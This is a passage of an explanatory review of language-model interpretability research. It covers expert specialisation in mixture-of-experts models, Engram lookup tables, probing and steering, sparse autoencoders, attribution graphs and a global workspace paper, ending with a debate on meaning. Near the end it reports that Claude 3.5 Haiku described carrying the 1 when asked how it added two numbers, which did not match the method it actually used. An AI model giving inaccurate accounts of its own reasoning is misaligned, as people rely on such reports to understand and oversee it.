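Developers still influence how the experts specialise. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained two types of router in the same way and found that the experts specialised to a similar degree. They concluded that the training recipe matters more than the routing formula. They classed 44–54% of the specialisation as syntactic rather than semantic, though their models had at most 559 million weights.

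### The same experts for every subject

If experts specialised by subject, law questions and biology questions would use different ones. Wang, Xu and colleagues tested this on OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite in *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026). They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, into nine domains. For each question, they recorded the share the router gave each expert at the last token. They then averaged these shares by domain and listed each domain's top *k* experts.

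They compared the lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of eight that share seven experts score 7/9, or 0.78. Two random lists of eight from 64 experts typically share one and score about 0.07. The average for all three models was 0.87, so the domains used almost the same experts.

A few experts ranked near the top in nearly every domain, and the researchers call them a standing committee. In the layers they describe in detail, the committee had two to five members and received 29.7% to 70.5% of the total routing weight. Words such as "which", "the" and "in" tended to go to committee members, while technical terms were spread over many other experts.

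The researchers also disabled the committee in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time. In the three layers they highlight, this cut the share of correct answers from 39% to 12%, 9% or 3%. They acknowledge that they didn't disable other experts for comparison. In the worst case, the model gave no answer to 38% of the questions and got about 5% of the rest right, below the 25% expected from guessing. That looks more like general disruption than the loss of a particular ability.

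Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain why different subjects can share experts. Because the router is a linear map, similar hidden states must get similar scores:

$$\lVert Rh_1 - Rh_2\rVert \le \lVert R\rVert\,\lVert h_1 - h_2\rVert$$

Here ‖*R*‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a vector. The paper proves a tighter version of this bound and confirms the pattern in five models. If the hidden states for a law question and a biology question are similar, the same experts will process both. This is likely at the last token of a multiple-choice question, because the model is about to pick a letter whatever the subject.

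Balancing the experts' use works against such sharing. Suppose every hidden state is the sum of a common part μ and an individual part. If the router gives μ the same score for every expert, say 5, all four scores in the earlier example rise by 5 and their ranking stays the same, so only the individual part affects the choice. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove, in a simplified setting, that the balancing term pushes the router towards scoring μ equally for all experts. GPT-OSS-20b's router suppresses the common direction in its later layers, while routers trained without a balancing term do not.

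### Narrow roles

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, reached a more favourable view of specialisation by examining what each expert does when it has the most effect. They measured the size of the expert's weighted output, $g_i(x)\lVert E_i(x)\rVert$, and collected the 20 passages where it was largest. A language model described the expert's role in one sentence, and the researchers tested that description on ten passages where the expert was active and ten where other experts were.

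They did this for every expert in 14 layers of OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8. (Answering "fits" for every passage would score 0.67.) The roles were often very specific:

| Model | Layer | Role |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 1 | continuing chemical and biological word endings, such as "-amine" |
| OLMoE | 4 | patents and legal citations |
| OLMoE | 15 | closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language |
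| ERNIE | 15 | continuing a phrase after words like "and" |
| Qwen3 | 44 | provinces, counties and districts of Iran |

Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks, not broad subjects. To test this further, they wrote prompts to match the descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts and measured how much each expert raised the score of the expected word. In most cases the expert was among the layer's top eight contributors, but this is weak evidence because only eight experts run, so any selected expert that raises the score at all is in the top eight. Stronger evidence is that the router consistently selected these experts on matching prompts but left them out 80% of the time on prompts written for other experts.

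They also divided the vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 groups and measured how much the words an expert promotes differ from the layer's average. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 narrow groups than with 10 broad ones. Part of that gap probably comes from the measure itself, which tends to give higher scores with finer groups because merging groups can only hide differences between two distributions, not create them.

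### Domain preferences inside mixed experts

An expert contains hundreds of neurons or more, and they needn't all serve the same purpose. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measured how much each neuron adds to the hidden state over a set of texts:

$$I = \sqrt{\sum_t \big(w(t)\,a(t)\big)^2}\;\lVert v\rVert$$

Here *w*(*t*) is the expert's weight at token *t*, *a*(*t*) is the neuron's activation, and *v* is the vector that the neuron adds. The nine groups of texts covered chat, code, maths, medicine and Chinese, most of them in both multiple-choice and free-text form. For each group, the researchers selected the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer.

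In six models, two separate samples of text from the same group shared 58–74% of their selected neurons. Samples from different groups shared 15–24%, compared with about 6% expected from random selection. Format mattered as well as subject. Multiple-choice and free-text material in the same category shared only 35%, averaged over several selection sizes.

Samples of the same group share 22–40 percentage points more of their selected neurons than they would if the same number were picked at random within each expert. The match therefore can't be explained by some experts having many selected neurons.

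To see how the neurons are distributed among experts, they counted only those that a single group had selected. Suppose medicine accounts for 10% of these neurons in a layer but 30% of those in one expert. That expert has three times its expected share of medical neurons, even though 70% of its neurons in this count belong to other groups. For a typical group, 13–23% of experts had significantly more than their expected share, and together these experts held 66–83% of the group's own neurons. The router also sent them a larger share of their own group's tokens than of other groups' tokens, by 4 to 26 percentage points. These experts therefore have domain preferences, but they still serve several domains.

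### How much the measures explain

Different models can't be the main reason for the disagreement, because all three of the studies that looked for domains or roles included versions of OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They measured different things:

| Study | Unit | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | expert | share of routing weight at the last token | the same few experts lead in every domain |
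| Herbst and colleagues | expert | strongest effects, and departure from the layer's average | narrow, describable roles |
| Zhou and colleagues | neuron | contribution to the hidden state | domain preferences within mixed experts |

Suppose expert A gets 40% of the routing weight on both law and medicine, while expert B gets 2% on law and 8% on medicine. Ranked by weight, A is far ahead of B in both domains. Measured by departure from the average, A isn't specialised, while B is four times as active on medicine as on law. The same router can therefore have both a standing committee of experts used heavily across domains and many specialists.

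The choice of text also contributes. Wang, Xu and colleagues used mainly multiple-choice questions, and Zhou and colleagues found that format alone changes which neurons matter. According to Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, a model can use nearly identical experts while reading prompts with different meanings, then different ones once it starts writing an answer. Zhou and colleagues also attribute some of the sharing between domains to tokens that occur in all of them, but most of the difference between domains remained when they compared only those tokens.

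Some disagreement remains. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared answers that different models gave to the same maths question and found that expert use overlapped by about 60%, no more than for answers to different questions. This result is hard to reconcile with a simple map from topics to experts, but it is compatible with Herbst and colleagues' descriptions. Those descriptions are based on the passages where an expert has its largest effect, so they may not cover what the expert usually does.

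It is also unclear whether the specialisation that Zhou and colleagues found is based on subject. Medical text differs from code in vocabulary and sentence structure, so a preference for medicine could be the sum of many narrow tasks that are common in medical writing. The evidence best fits a small core of widely used experts and many others with narrow, overlapping preferences. None of these studies found a layer neatly divided into one expert per subject.

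### How Engram looks up a phrase

Engram, which Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, developed at DeepSeek and Peking University, gives short sequences such as "Miles Davis" vectors of their own, in addition to the embeddings of single tokens. At each position it works as follows:

- It merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space. This reduces a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
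- It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens.
- A fixed formula, called a hash function, turns each sequence into a row number. Eight different hash functions point into eight different tables.
- It joins the retrieved rows into one long vector *e*.

A table with a row for every possible sequence would be impossibly large, so some sequences have to share rows. With several tables, two sequences that share a row in one table can still have different rows in another. Suppose the IDs of "Miles", "Bette" and "Davis" are 12, 19 and 5, and a simple hash multiplies the first ID by 3, adds the second and takes the remainder after dividing by the number of rows in the table. Before the division, "Miles Davis" gives 41 and "Bette Davis" gives 62. In a table with 7 rows, both go to row 6. In a table with 11 rows, they go to rows 8 and 7, so their combined vectors still differ.

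The retrieved vector is the same wherever the phrase occurs, which may be wrong for the context. A gate therefore compares it with the hidden state, which already reflects the earlier text:

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h)\cdot \mathrm{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,W_V e$$

Here *d* is the length of the hidden state, and σ is the logistic function. If the fraction is 2, the gate is 0.88 and most of the retrieved vector gets through, while a fraction of −2 gives a gate of 0.12. The original design also mixes in results from a few neighbouring positions, which made little difference. Training adjusts the table's rows and the matrices together with the rest of the model.

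A router can't select an expert until the model has computed the hidden state, but Engram's row numbers depend only on the text. A computer can therefore fetch the rows in advance from ordinary memory, which is cheaper and more plentiful than memory on the AI chip. When Cheng and colleagues stored a table of 100 billion parameters this way, the model ran at most 2.8% slower.

### More memory or more experts?

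A mixture of experts has many parameters that it doesn't use for a given token. Cheng and colleagues tested how best to divide these parameters between experts and lookup tables. At two model sizes, about 6 and 10 billion parameters, giving 20–25% to the tables worked best. Prediction was worse with experts alone, and also when the tables got too large a share. In the larger model, the best split lowered the loss from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109, so the correct next token got about 1.4% more probability on average.

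They then trained two models, each with 26.7 billion parameters, on the same 262 billion tokens. The model with Engram had 55 selectable experts per layer instead of 72, which freed 5.7 billion parameters for memory.

| Test | Experts only | With Engram | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 3.0 |
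| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
| PopQA (facts, including obscure ones) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |

The paper's abstract gives the gain on MMLU as 3.4 points, but that is the figure for MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the test.

The comparison is fair because both models had the same size, data and computation per token, but it includes only one model of each kind. Surprisingly, the memory for phrases helped least on the two tests of plain factual recall. One possible reason is that the experts-only model could already store about as many facts in its MLPs, so moving them to a table mainly freed other parts of the network.

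### Does the lookup free the early layers?

Cheng and colleagues favour this explanation. They cite an earlier analysis of how a model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the last token, the first layers represent only the country. The title appears around layer 4, and Diana herself at layer 6. A lookup table could supply some of this information at once and leave more layers for other work.

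Several results fit the idea:

- With the logit lens, the Engram model's early layers were closer to its final prediction than those of the experts-only model.
- When the researchers compared how layers arrange a set of names, layer 5 of the Engram model was most similar to about layer 12 of the other.
- In a 12-layer model, a single Engram module worked best at layer 2 and became less useful the deeper they placed it.

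The logit lens result is the weakest evidence. A table keyed to the last few tokens can supply likely next words directly, so early predictions could improve even if the layers did nothing new as a result. The similarity between layers 5 and 12 is harder to explain that way, but it doesn't show what the later layers do instead.

A test on long documents comes closer. The researchers took the Engram model from the point in training where its loss matched the finished experts-only model's, then trained both to handle longer texts. The Engram model scored 97.0% against 84.2% at finding several items in a long text and 87.2% against 77.0% at following chains of variables, but was slightly worse at finding a single item (97.6% against 100%). A table of two- and three-token phrases can't find anything in a long document by itself, so the gains probably come from freeing attention from piecing together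 common phrases.

### Facts in the tables

To find out what the trained model stores in its tables, Cheng and colleagues set Engram's output to zero. Scores on factual tests fell to 29–44% of their earlier values, while reading comprehension scores fell only to 81–93%. The rest of the network had never run without the tables, so some of the loss may reflect disruption rather than missing facts. But general disruption should have hurt reading comprehension more than this.

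*Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a released model with Engram. The model's accuracy on PopQA fell by 36.8 points from about 52%. It still gave well-formed answers, but with the wrong facts.

Their measurements also show that the gate's value varies by token. In the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", it is 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". When the researchers compressed the tables to about one bit per number, the model answered Ellen Gilchrist instead of Anthony Burgess. Compression lowered the score by 6.2 points on the least popular quarter of PopQA's subjects but by only 1.5 on the most popular, so the tables seem to matter most for facts about obscure subjects.

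The gate also responds to context. In a later module, the row for "a good" had a far stronger effect in "key to a good holiday" than in "there is a good and clear reason".

### Released models with lookup tables

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a mixture of experts with 552 billion parameters, in September 2026. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes two Engram modules with 196 billion parameters between them. The modules look up sequences of two, three and four tokens and omit the step that mixes neighbouring positions.

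The model also has 384 selectable experts per layer, of which each token uses six, plus one shared expert. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model, notes that image tokens have a separate adjustment to their router scores so that they don't compete with text for the same experts. The developers use this adjustment to influence which experts process image tokens, but they don't assign any expert a subject.

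Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses a similar design under the name Per-Layer Embedding, according to Chen and colleagues. It has one module, in the second layer, for sequences of two and three tokens. *FactorEngram* (2026) lists at least five further variants by other researchers.

### Does "bolted on" fit?

For experts, it doesn't. There is no finished model underneath OLMoE's experts to go back to, because they are its MLP layers.

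Upcycling comes closer to attaching specialist networks to a finished model, but it doesn't do so either. Developers copy the model's MLPs several times, add a router and continue training, so the experts start out identical. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that upcycling is why the experts in one of Mistral's models show little specialisation.

Engram looks more like an attachment. Its tables can sit in a different kind of memory from the rest of the model, and it adds a vector to the hidden state much as an adapter does. "Specialist" also suits it better than most experts, since its tables have a fixed and fairly narrow function. But DeepSeek trained the tables together with the rest of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which came to depend on them for many of its facts. A table trained for a frozen model would be an attachment.

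## What do stored relations leave unexplained?

A complete list of the relations in a model's hidden states, such as which city is the capital of France or what Box 1 contains, wouldn't explain how the model reaches a particular answer, because a model can encode a relation without using it to answer. The list also wouldn't show the order in which the model combines relations or settle whether combining them amounts to understanding.

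### Readable but unused

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen model 400 short patient cases, 144 of which described a hazard such as an overdose. The model's answers flagged only 65 of the hazards. Yet a linear probe on its hidden states scored a randomly chosen hazardous case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 98.2% of the time.

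The researchers then tried to make the model act on this information. They trained a sparse autoencoder on its hidden states and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They set the top 20 features to levels typical of hazards the model had detected. This didn't correct any missed hazards or disrupt any correct detections.

Changing random features in the experiment had no effect either, so the intervention may simply have been too weak. The probe's score may also overstate how well it detects hazards. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real messages, so a probe that only told the two sources apart would score about 83%. Pushing the hidden state strongly in another direction, from the average missed hazard towards the average detected one, worked better, correcting 19 of 79 missed hazards and spoiling 4 of 65 correct detections.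 Changing the hidden state can therefore change the answer, but about three-quarters of the missed hazards remained.

Part of the difficulty is that reading a property and changing it can require different directions, as in the earlier example of gender and language. Irrelevant variation in the hidden states alone can cause this. Suppose the first number in a hidden state is 1 for a true sentence or 0 for a false one, plus some irrelevant amount *n*, and the second number is just *n*. A true sentence with *n* = 3 gives (4, 3), and a false one with *n* = 5 gives (5, 5). The false sentence has the higher first number, but subtracting the second number from the first gives 1 for the true sentence and 0 for the false one. The best probe is therefore (1, −1). On average, though, true and false sentences differ only by (1, 0), so adding (1, −1) to a hidden state would also change the second number,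 which is unrelated to truth.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here Δμ is the difference between the two averages, and Σ is the covariance of the hidden states within each class. If *n* has a variance of 1, the formula gives the direction (1 + λ, −1), which turns from (1, −1) towards (1, 0) as λ grows. The researchers tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models, and scaled each push so that every direction changed the predictions on neutral text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best directions for steering were closer to Δμ than the best directions for probing were.

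Some negative results are hard to interpret. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) found that probes on the Pythia models were almost perfect from early in training, but steering along the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model size and training stage. The models may not have used the information the probes detected. It is also possible that the probe's direction was the wrong one to push along, or that the push, which was only one unit in the main test, was too small.

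A model sometimes uses stored information to answer one question but not another. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with one trait. At the tokens describing one character, a probe could also read the previous character's trait. The model stores this second copy of the trait in a different format, and uses it to work out who came after Alice or whether two neighbouring characters have conflicting traits. But when asked for the name of the tall character, the model uses only the copy at that character's own tokens, although the second copy also contains the answer.

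This limit may explain why open-weight models did little better than chance on questions about sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", where the word "food" completes two facts at once. Newer models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could answer these questions.

### More concepts than dimensions

Hidden states are also hard to read because a model seems to represent more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. Researchers call this superposition. Three concepts can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

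$$a = (1,\ 0),\qquad b = (-0.5,\ 0.87),\qquad c = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

If *a* and *b* are both present, the hidden state is their sum, (0.5, 0.87). Its dot product is about 0.5 with *a* and with *b*, and −1 with *c*, so counting only positive values correctly identifies *a* and *b*. If all three are present, they sum to zero and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only when few of the concepts are active at a time. A model with thousands of dimensions can fit far more directions with much less interference.

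A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate concepts. It turns a hidden state *h* into a much longer list of features *f*, most of which should be zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e),\qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction for one feature. In a common version, training minimises

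$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features. In the example, (0.5, 0.87) equals *a* + *b*, but it also equals 2*a* + 2*b* + *c*, because the three directions add up to zero. The features sum to 2 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours the simpler description. Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find. They name the features afterwards, usually by reading the texts that activate them.

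### Are the features the model's own units?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With about 131,000 features on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, the autoencoders shared only 30% of their features. If the features were the units in which the model computes, separate training runs should find the same ones. They concluded that researchers should treat the features as a useful way to divide up the model's activation space, not as a list of what the model truly uses.

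In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found two further problems. First, a smaller autoencoder's list of features was incomplete. When they moved features into it from a larger autoencoder, some added information it had missed. Second, a feature may not be a basic unit. They used another autoencoder to break features down, often into parts that people could interpret. A feature for Miles Davis, for example, might consist of parts for jazz and for trumpets.

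*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites tests by Kantamneni and colleagues in which the features didn't consistently outperform simple linear methods at detecting properties.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. The features that reappear across training runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild the hidden states and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare details of wording, but groups of them span the same low-dimensional spaces in each run. For example, two autoencoders might both find the circle of months but describe its plane with different pairs of axes.

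There is therefore better evidence that the shared spaces are part of the model than there is for most individual features. But researchers have to intervene on the spaces to establish that the model uses them, because reproducibility alone doesn't show this.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, recalled a fact in two steps without writing out the first. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could do this by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, or by first identifying Texas, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

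To find out, the researchers replaced the model's MLP neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret. These resemble a sparse autoencoder's features but are trained to reproduce what the MLP layers compute. The copy isn't exact, so the researchers added error terms to make up the difference on each prompt. They also held the attention shares fixed at the original model's values. They then calculated how strongly each active feature influenced later ones, removed the weak links, and grouped related features by hand to produce an attribution graph.

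In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate others that favour naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features both support "Austin". Dallas also links directly to "Austin", so the two-step route and a shortcut operate together.

Because the graph describes the replacement, the researchers tested it by changing the same features in Claude itself:

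| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| suppress the Dallas features | Texas features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| suppress the "capital" features | features for naming a capital weaken, but Texas features hardly change |
| suppress the features for naming a capital | the model gives answers that aren't capitals |
| replace the Texas features with California ones | the model answers "Sacramento" |

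The California features came from a prompt about Oakland. This last change, swapping one state for another, is the best evidence for two steps, because the rest of the computation produced the capital of whichever state the researchers put in. Some of the other agreement between the graph and the model is automatic. The method holds features before a chosen layer at their altered values, so direct effects there have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

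### Planning a rhyme

The second example begins with the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, which suggests that it planned the rhyme in advance rather than looking for one only at the end.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at that token, the model tended to end with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. When they also suppressed "habit" and added a feature for "green" from another poem, the model became more likely to end with "green". The same change had no effect at any other token. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time.

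A list of stored relations could include the fact that "rabbit" rhymes with "grab it", but it wouldn't show that the model chooses "rabbit" at the line break and then writes the six words that lead up to it.

However, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, either the model didn't plan or the method had no feature for the planned word. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) cites later experiments by Ma and Rui in which the effects of changing a future rhyme depended on the model and on where they intervened.

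The tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and the published cases are successes. Even in those cases, the graph covers only a small part of the computation. It takes the attention shares as given, so it can miss an important step. When Claude gives the opposite of "small", for example, the features for "opposite" seem to work partly by changing which tokens the attention heads draw information from, and the graph omits that effect.

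### A small workspace

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) proposes that the concepts a model reasons with occupy a small, special part of its hidden states. Its main idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to the theory, most of the brain's processing is automatic and separate, and a person can report or reason with information only once it enters a workspace that many other processes can read.

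The researchers looked for something similar with the Jacobian lens, which gives a direction $v_t$ for each token *t* that the model might go on to write. They define the J-space part of a hidden state as its best approximation by a small set *S* of these directions:

$$h_J = \sum_{t\in S} c_t\,v_t,\qquad c_t \ge 0,\qquad |S| \le 25$$

This part accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the hidden states. Variance only measures how large the part is, so the researchers tested its importance by measuring how strongly a hidden state contained each of two concepts and swapping the two amounts. For example, if "spider" were the direction (1, 0, 0) and "ant" were (0, 1, 0), the state (3, 0.5, 7) would become (0.5, 3, 7).

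Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. It answers 6 after a swap from "spider" to "ant". Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

To check whether the J-space is special, the researchers made vectors for the unspoken concepts without using the lens, then split each vector into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part had about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in 6% when they also kept the J-space part fixed. A similar result for words the model reports is weaker evidence, because the lens selects directions by their effect on what the model writes.

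The workspace paper also contains a cleaner case of readable but unused information than the patient cases. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question:

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| name the language | Spanish | French |
| name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
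| say whether the passage changes language partway through | yes | yes |

The researchers could read "Spanish" with the lens about equally often in all four tasks. Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly every answer in the first two tasks but had little effect in the other two. The model needs information about the language to continue in Spanish, but that information must come from somewhere other than the representation the researchers changed.

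Removing the strongest J-space directions at each token also affected some tasks more than others. The heaviest version reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely affected sentiment judgements and multiple-choice answers. Accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, probably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

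The lens might list "spider", "legs" and "eight", but it doesn't show how the model binds them together. Some tasks also have less access to the workspace than others. When the researchers applied the same swap, such as France to China, to questions about capitals, languages, continents and so on, the model gave the predicted answer in 76 of 192 cases, or 101 at double strength.

### The workspace paper's critics

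Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues call the result a landmark. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the brain theory, so they have a stake in its success. The commentary also lists differences between Claude and a brain. For example, the brain's workspace keeps its contents active through feedback loops, which are largely absent within a single pass through a transformer.

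Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced several of the findings in a Qwen model with 27 billion weights. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he accepts that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, but considers the lens only a rough way to read it. He recommends the lens more for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

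Nanda also considered a simpler explanation for the two-step results. If the vector for Paris is roughly the vector for France plus a "capital" direction, as in word2vec, then swapping France for China might work by partly swapping Paris for Beijing. If so, swapping the countries and swapping the capitals should start to work at about the same layer. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which is good evidence against the simpler explanation. In the Qwen model, however, the two swaps were about equally effective for some prompts.

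The writer and neuroscientist Erik Hoel is much more critical. In *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, he argues that the researchers dropped most of the requirements for a global workspace except those that naturally come with the ability to report something. He also points out that, by the researchers' own account, the older logit lens already finds much of the same structure. Both objections are fair, but they concern the name and the tool's novelty more than the swaps. The workspace paper takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

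A hobbyist's test on two GPT-2 models failed to reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens. The Jacobian lens was worse at recovering the model's next word in all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and in 22 of 23 in the larger. It was also worse at predicting words further ahead, which should be its strength. The smaller sample, at most 150 stretches of text instead of 1,000 prompts, probably doesn't explain the result, since Nanda notes that even ten prompts work almost as well. However, the logit lens is unusually good on GPT-2, these models are very small by current standards, and the test included no swaps or two-step questions. The result is a reason to distrust the Jacobian lens on small models, but it is little evidence about whether large models have a workspace.

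### Do relations among tokens amount to meaning?

Even a complete trace of how Claude identifies Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas wouldn't settle whether Claude understands what a capital is. People who disagree about this can accept the same experimental results.

Sceptics point out that a text-only model learns only how tokens relate to other tokens. Someone who knew no Chinese and had only a Chinese dictionary could learn which words are used to define which, but every definition would lead to more Chinese words. They might never discover that one of the words refers to horses. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem. A larger dictionary wouldn't obviously help, because it would still connect words only to other words.

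Kelly makes a related objection in *Compression Dynamics Control*. A person's claim normally rests on evidence, such as an observation or a calculation. According to Kelly, a language model reproduces the patterns of such claims without their connection to the evidence, so it can produce a fluent, plausible sentence with nothing to support it.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds 36 and 59 by estimating that the sum is near 92, separately working out that the last digit is 5, and combining the two to get 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as schools teach. This matches what people write about addition, but not what the model did. People also give false accounts of their own thinking, as Dehaene and Naccache point out, so this failure alone can't show that a model understands nothing.

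The best argument that models understand concepts is that a concept's meaning depends at least partly on how someone uses it. Understanding "France" includes drawing the right conclusions about its capital, language and continent. When a single swap from France to China changes all three answers correctly, the model's representation has that kind of role. The addition features have it too. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in journal citations, where the model has to work out a year from a volume number. Replacing it with the feature for 9 plus 9 changed a predicted year from 1995 to 1998. Word association doesn't easily explain this change, because the citation contains no addition problem.

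Defenders also answer the dictionary argument by pointing out that most people who know that Miles Davis played the trumpet never met him and learned it from other people's words. A model's training text comes from people who have seen and heard things, so the model's words may be connected to the world through those people in the same way. The relations aren't arbitrary either, since Murphy and Brostow could rotate directions from a text-only Llama model and use them in image classifiers.

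But the researchers found the rotation by matching words shared by the two models. A sceptic can reply that, although the two structures are similar, people still had to supply the link between them. A person who learns about Miles Davis from a book has also heard other trumpets, or at least other sounds. An image encoder gives a model a similar connection, though this connection is usually learned from captions written by people.

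Much of the disagreement is therefore about which of these things "understanding" requires. If it requires direct contact with the world, no experiment on the hidden states of a text-only model can establish it. Defenders hold that it requires using concepts correctly, which researchers can test. The results so far are uneven, so by this standard a model can understand one relation well and another hardly at all. For instance, models often recall a fact in only one direction and miss the consequences of an edited fact.
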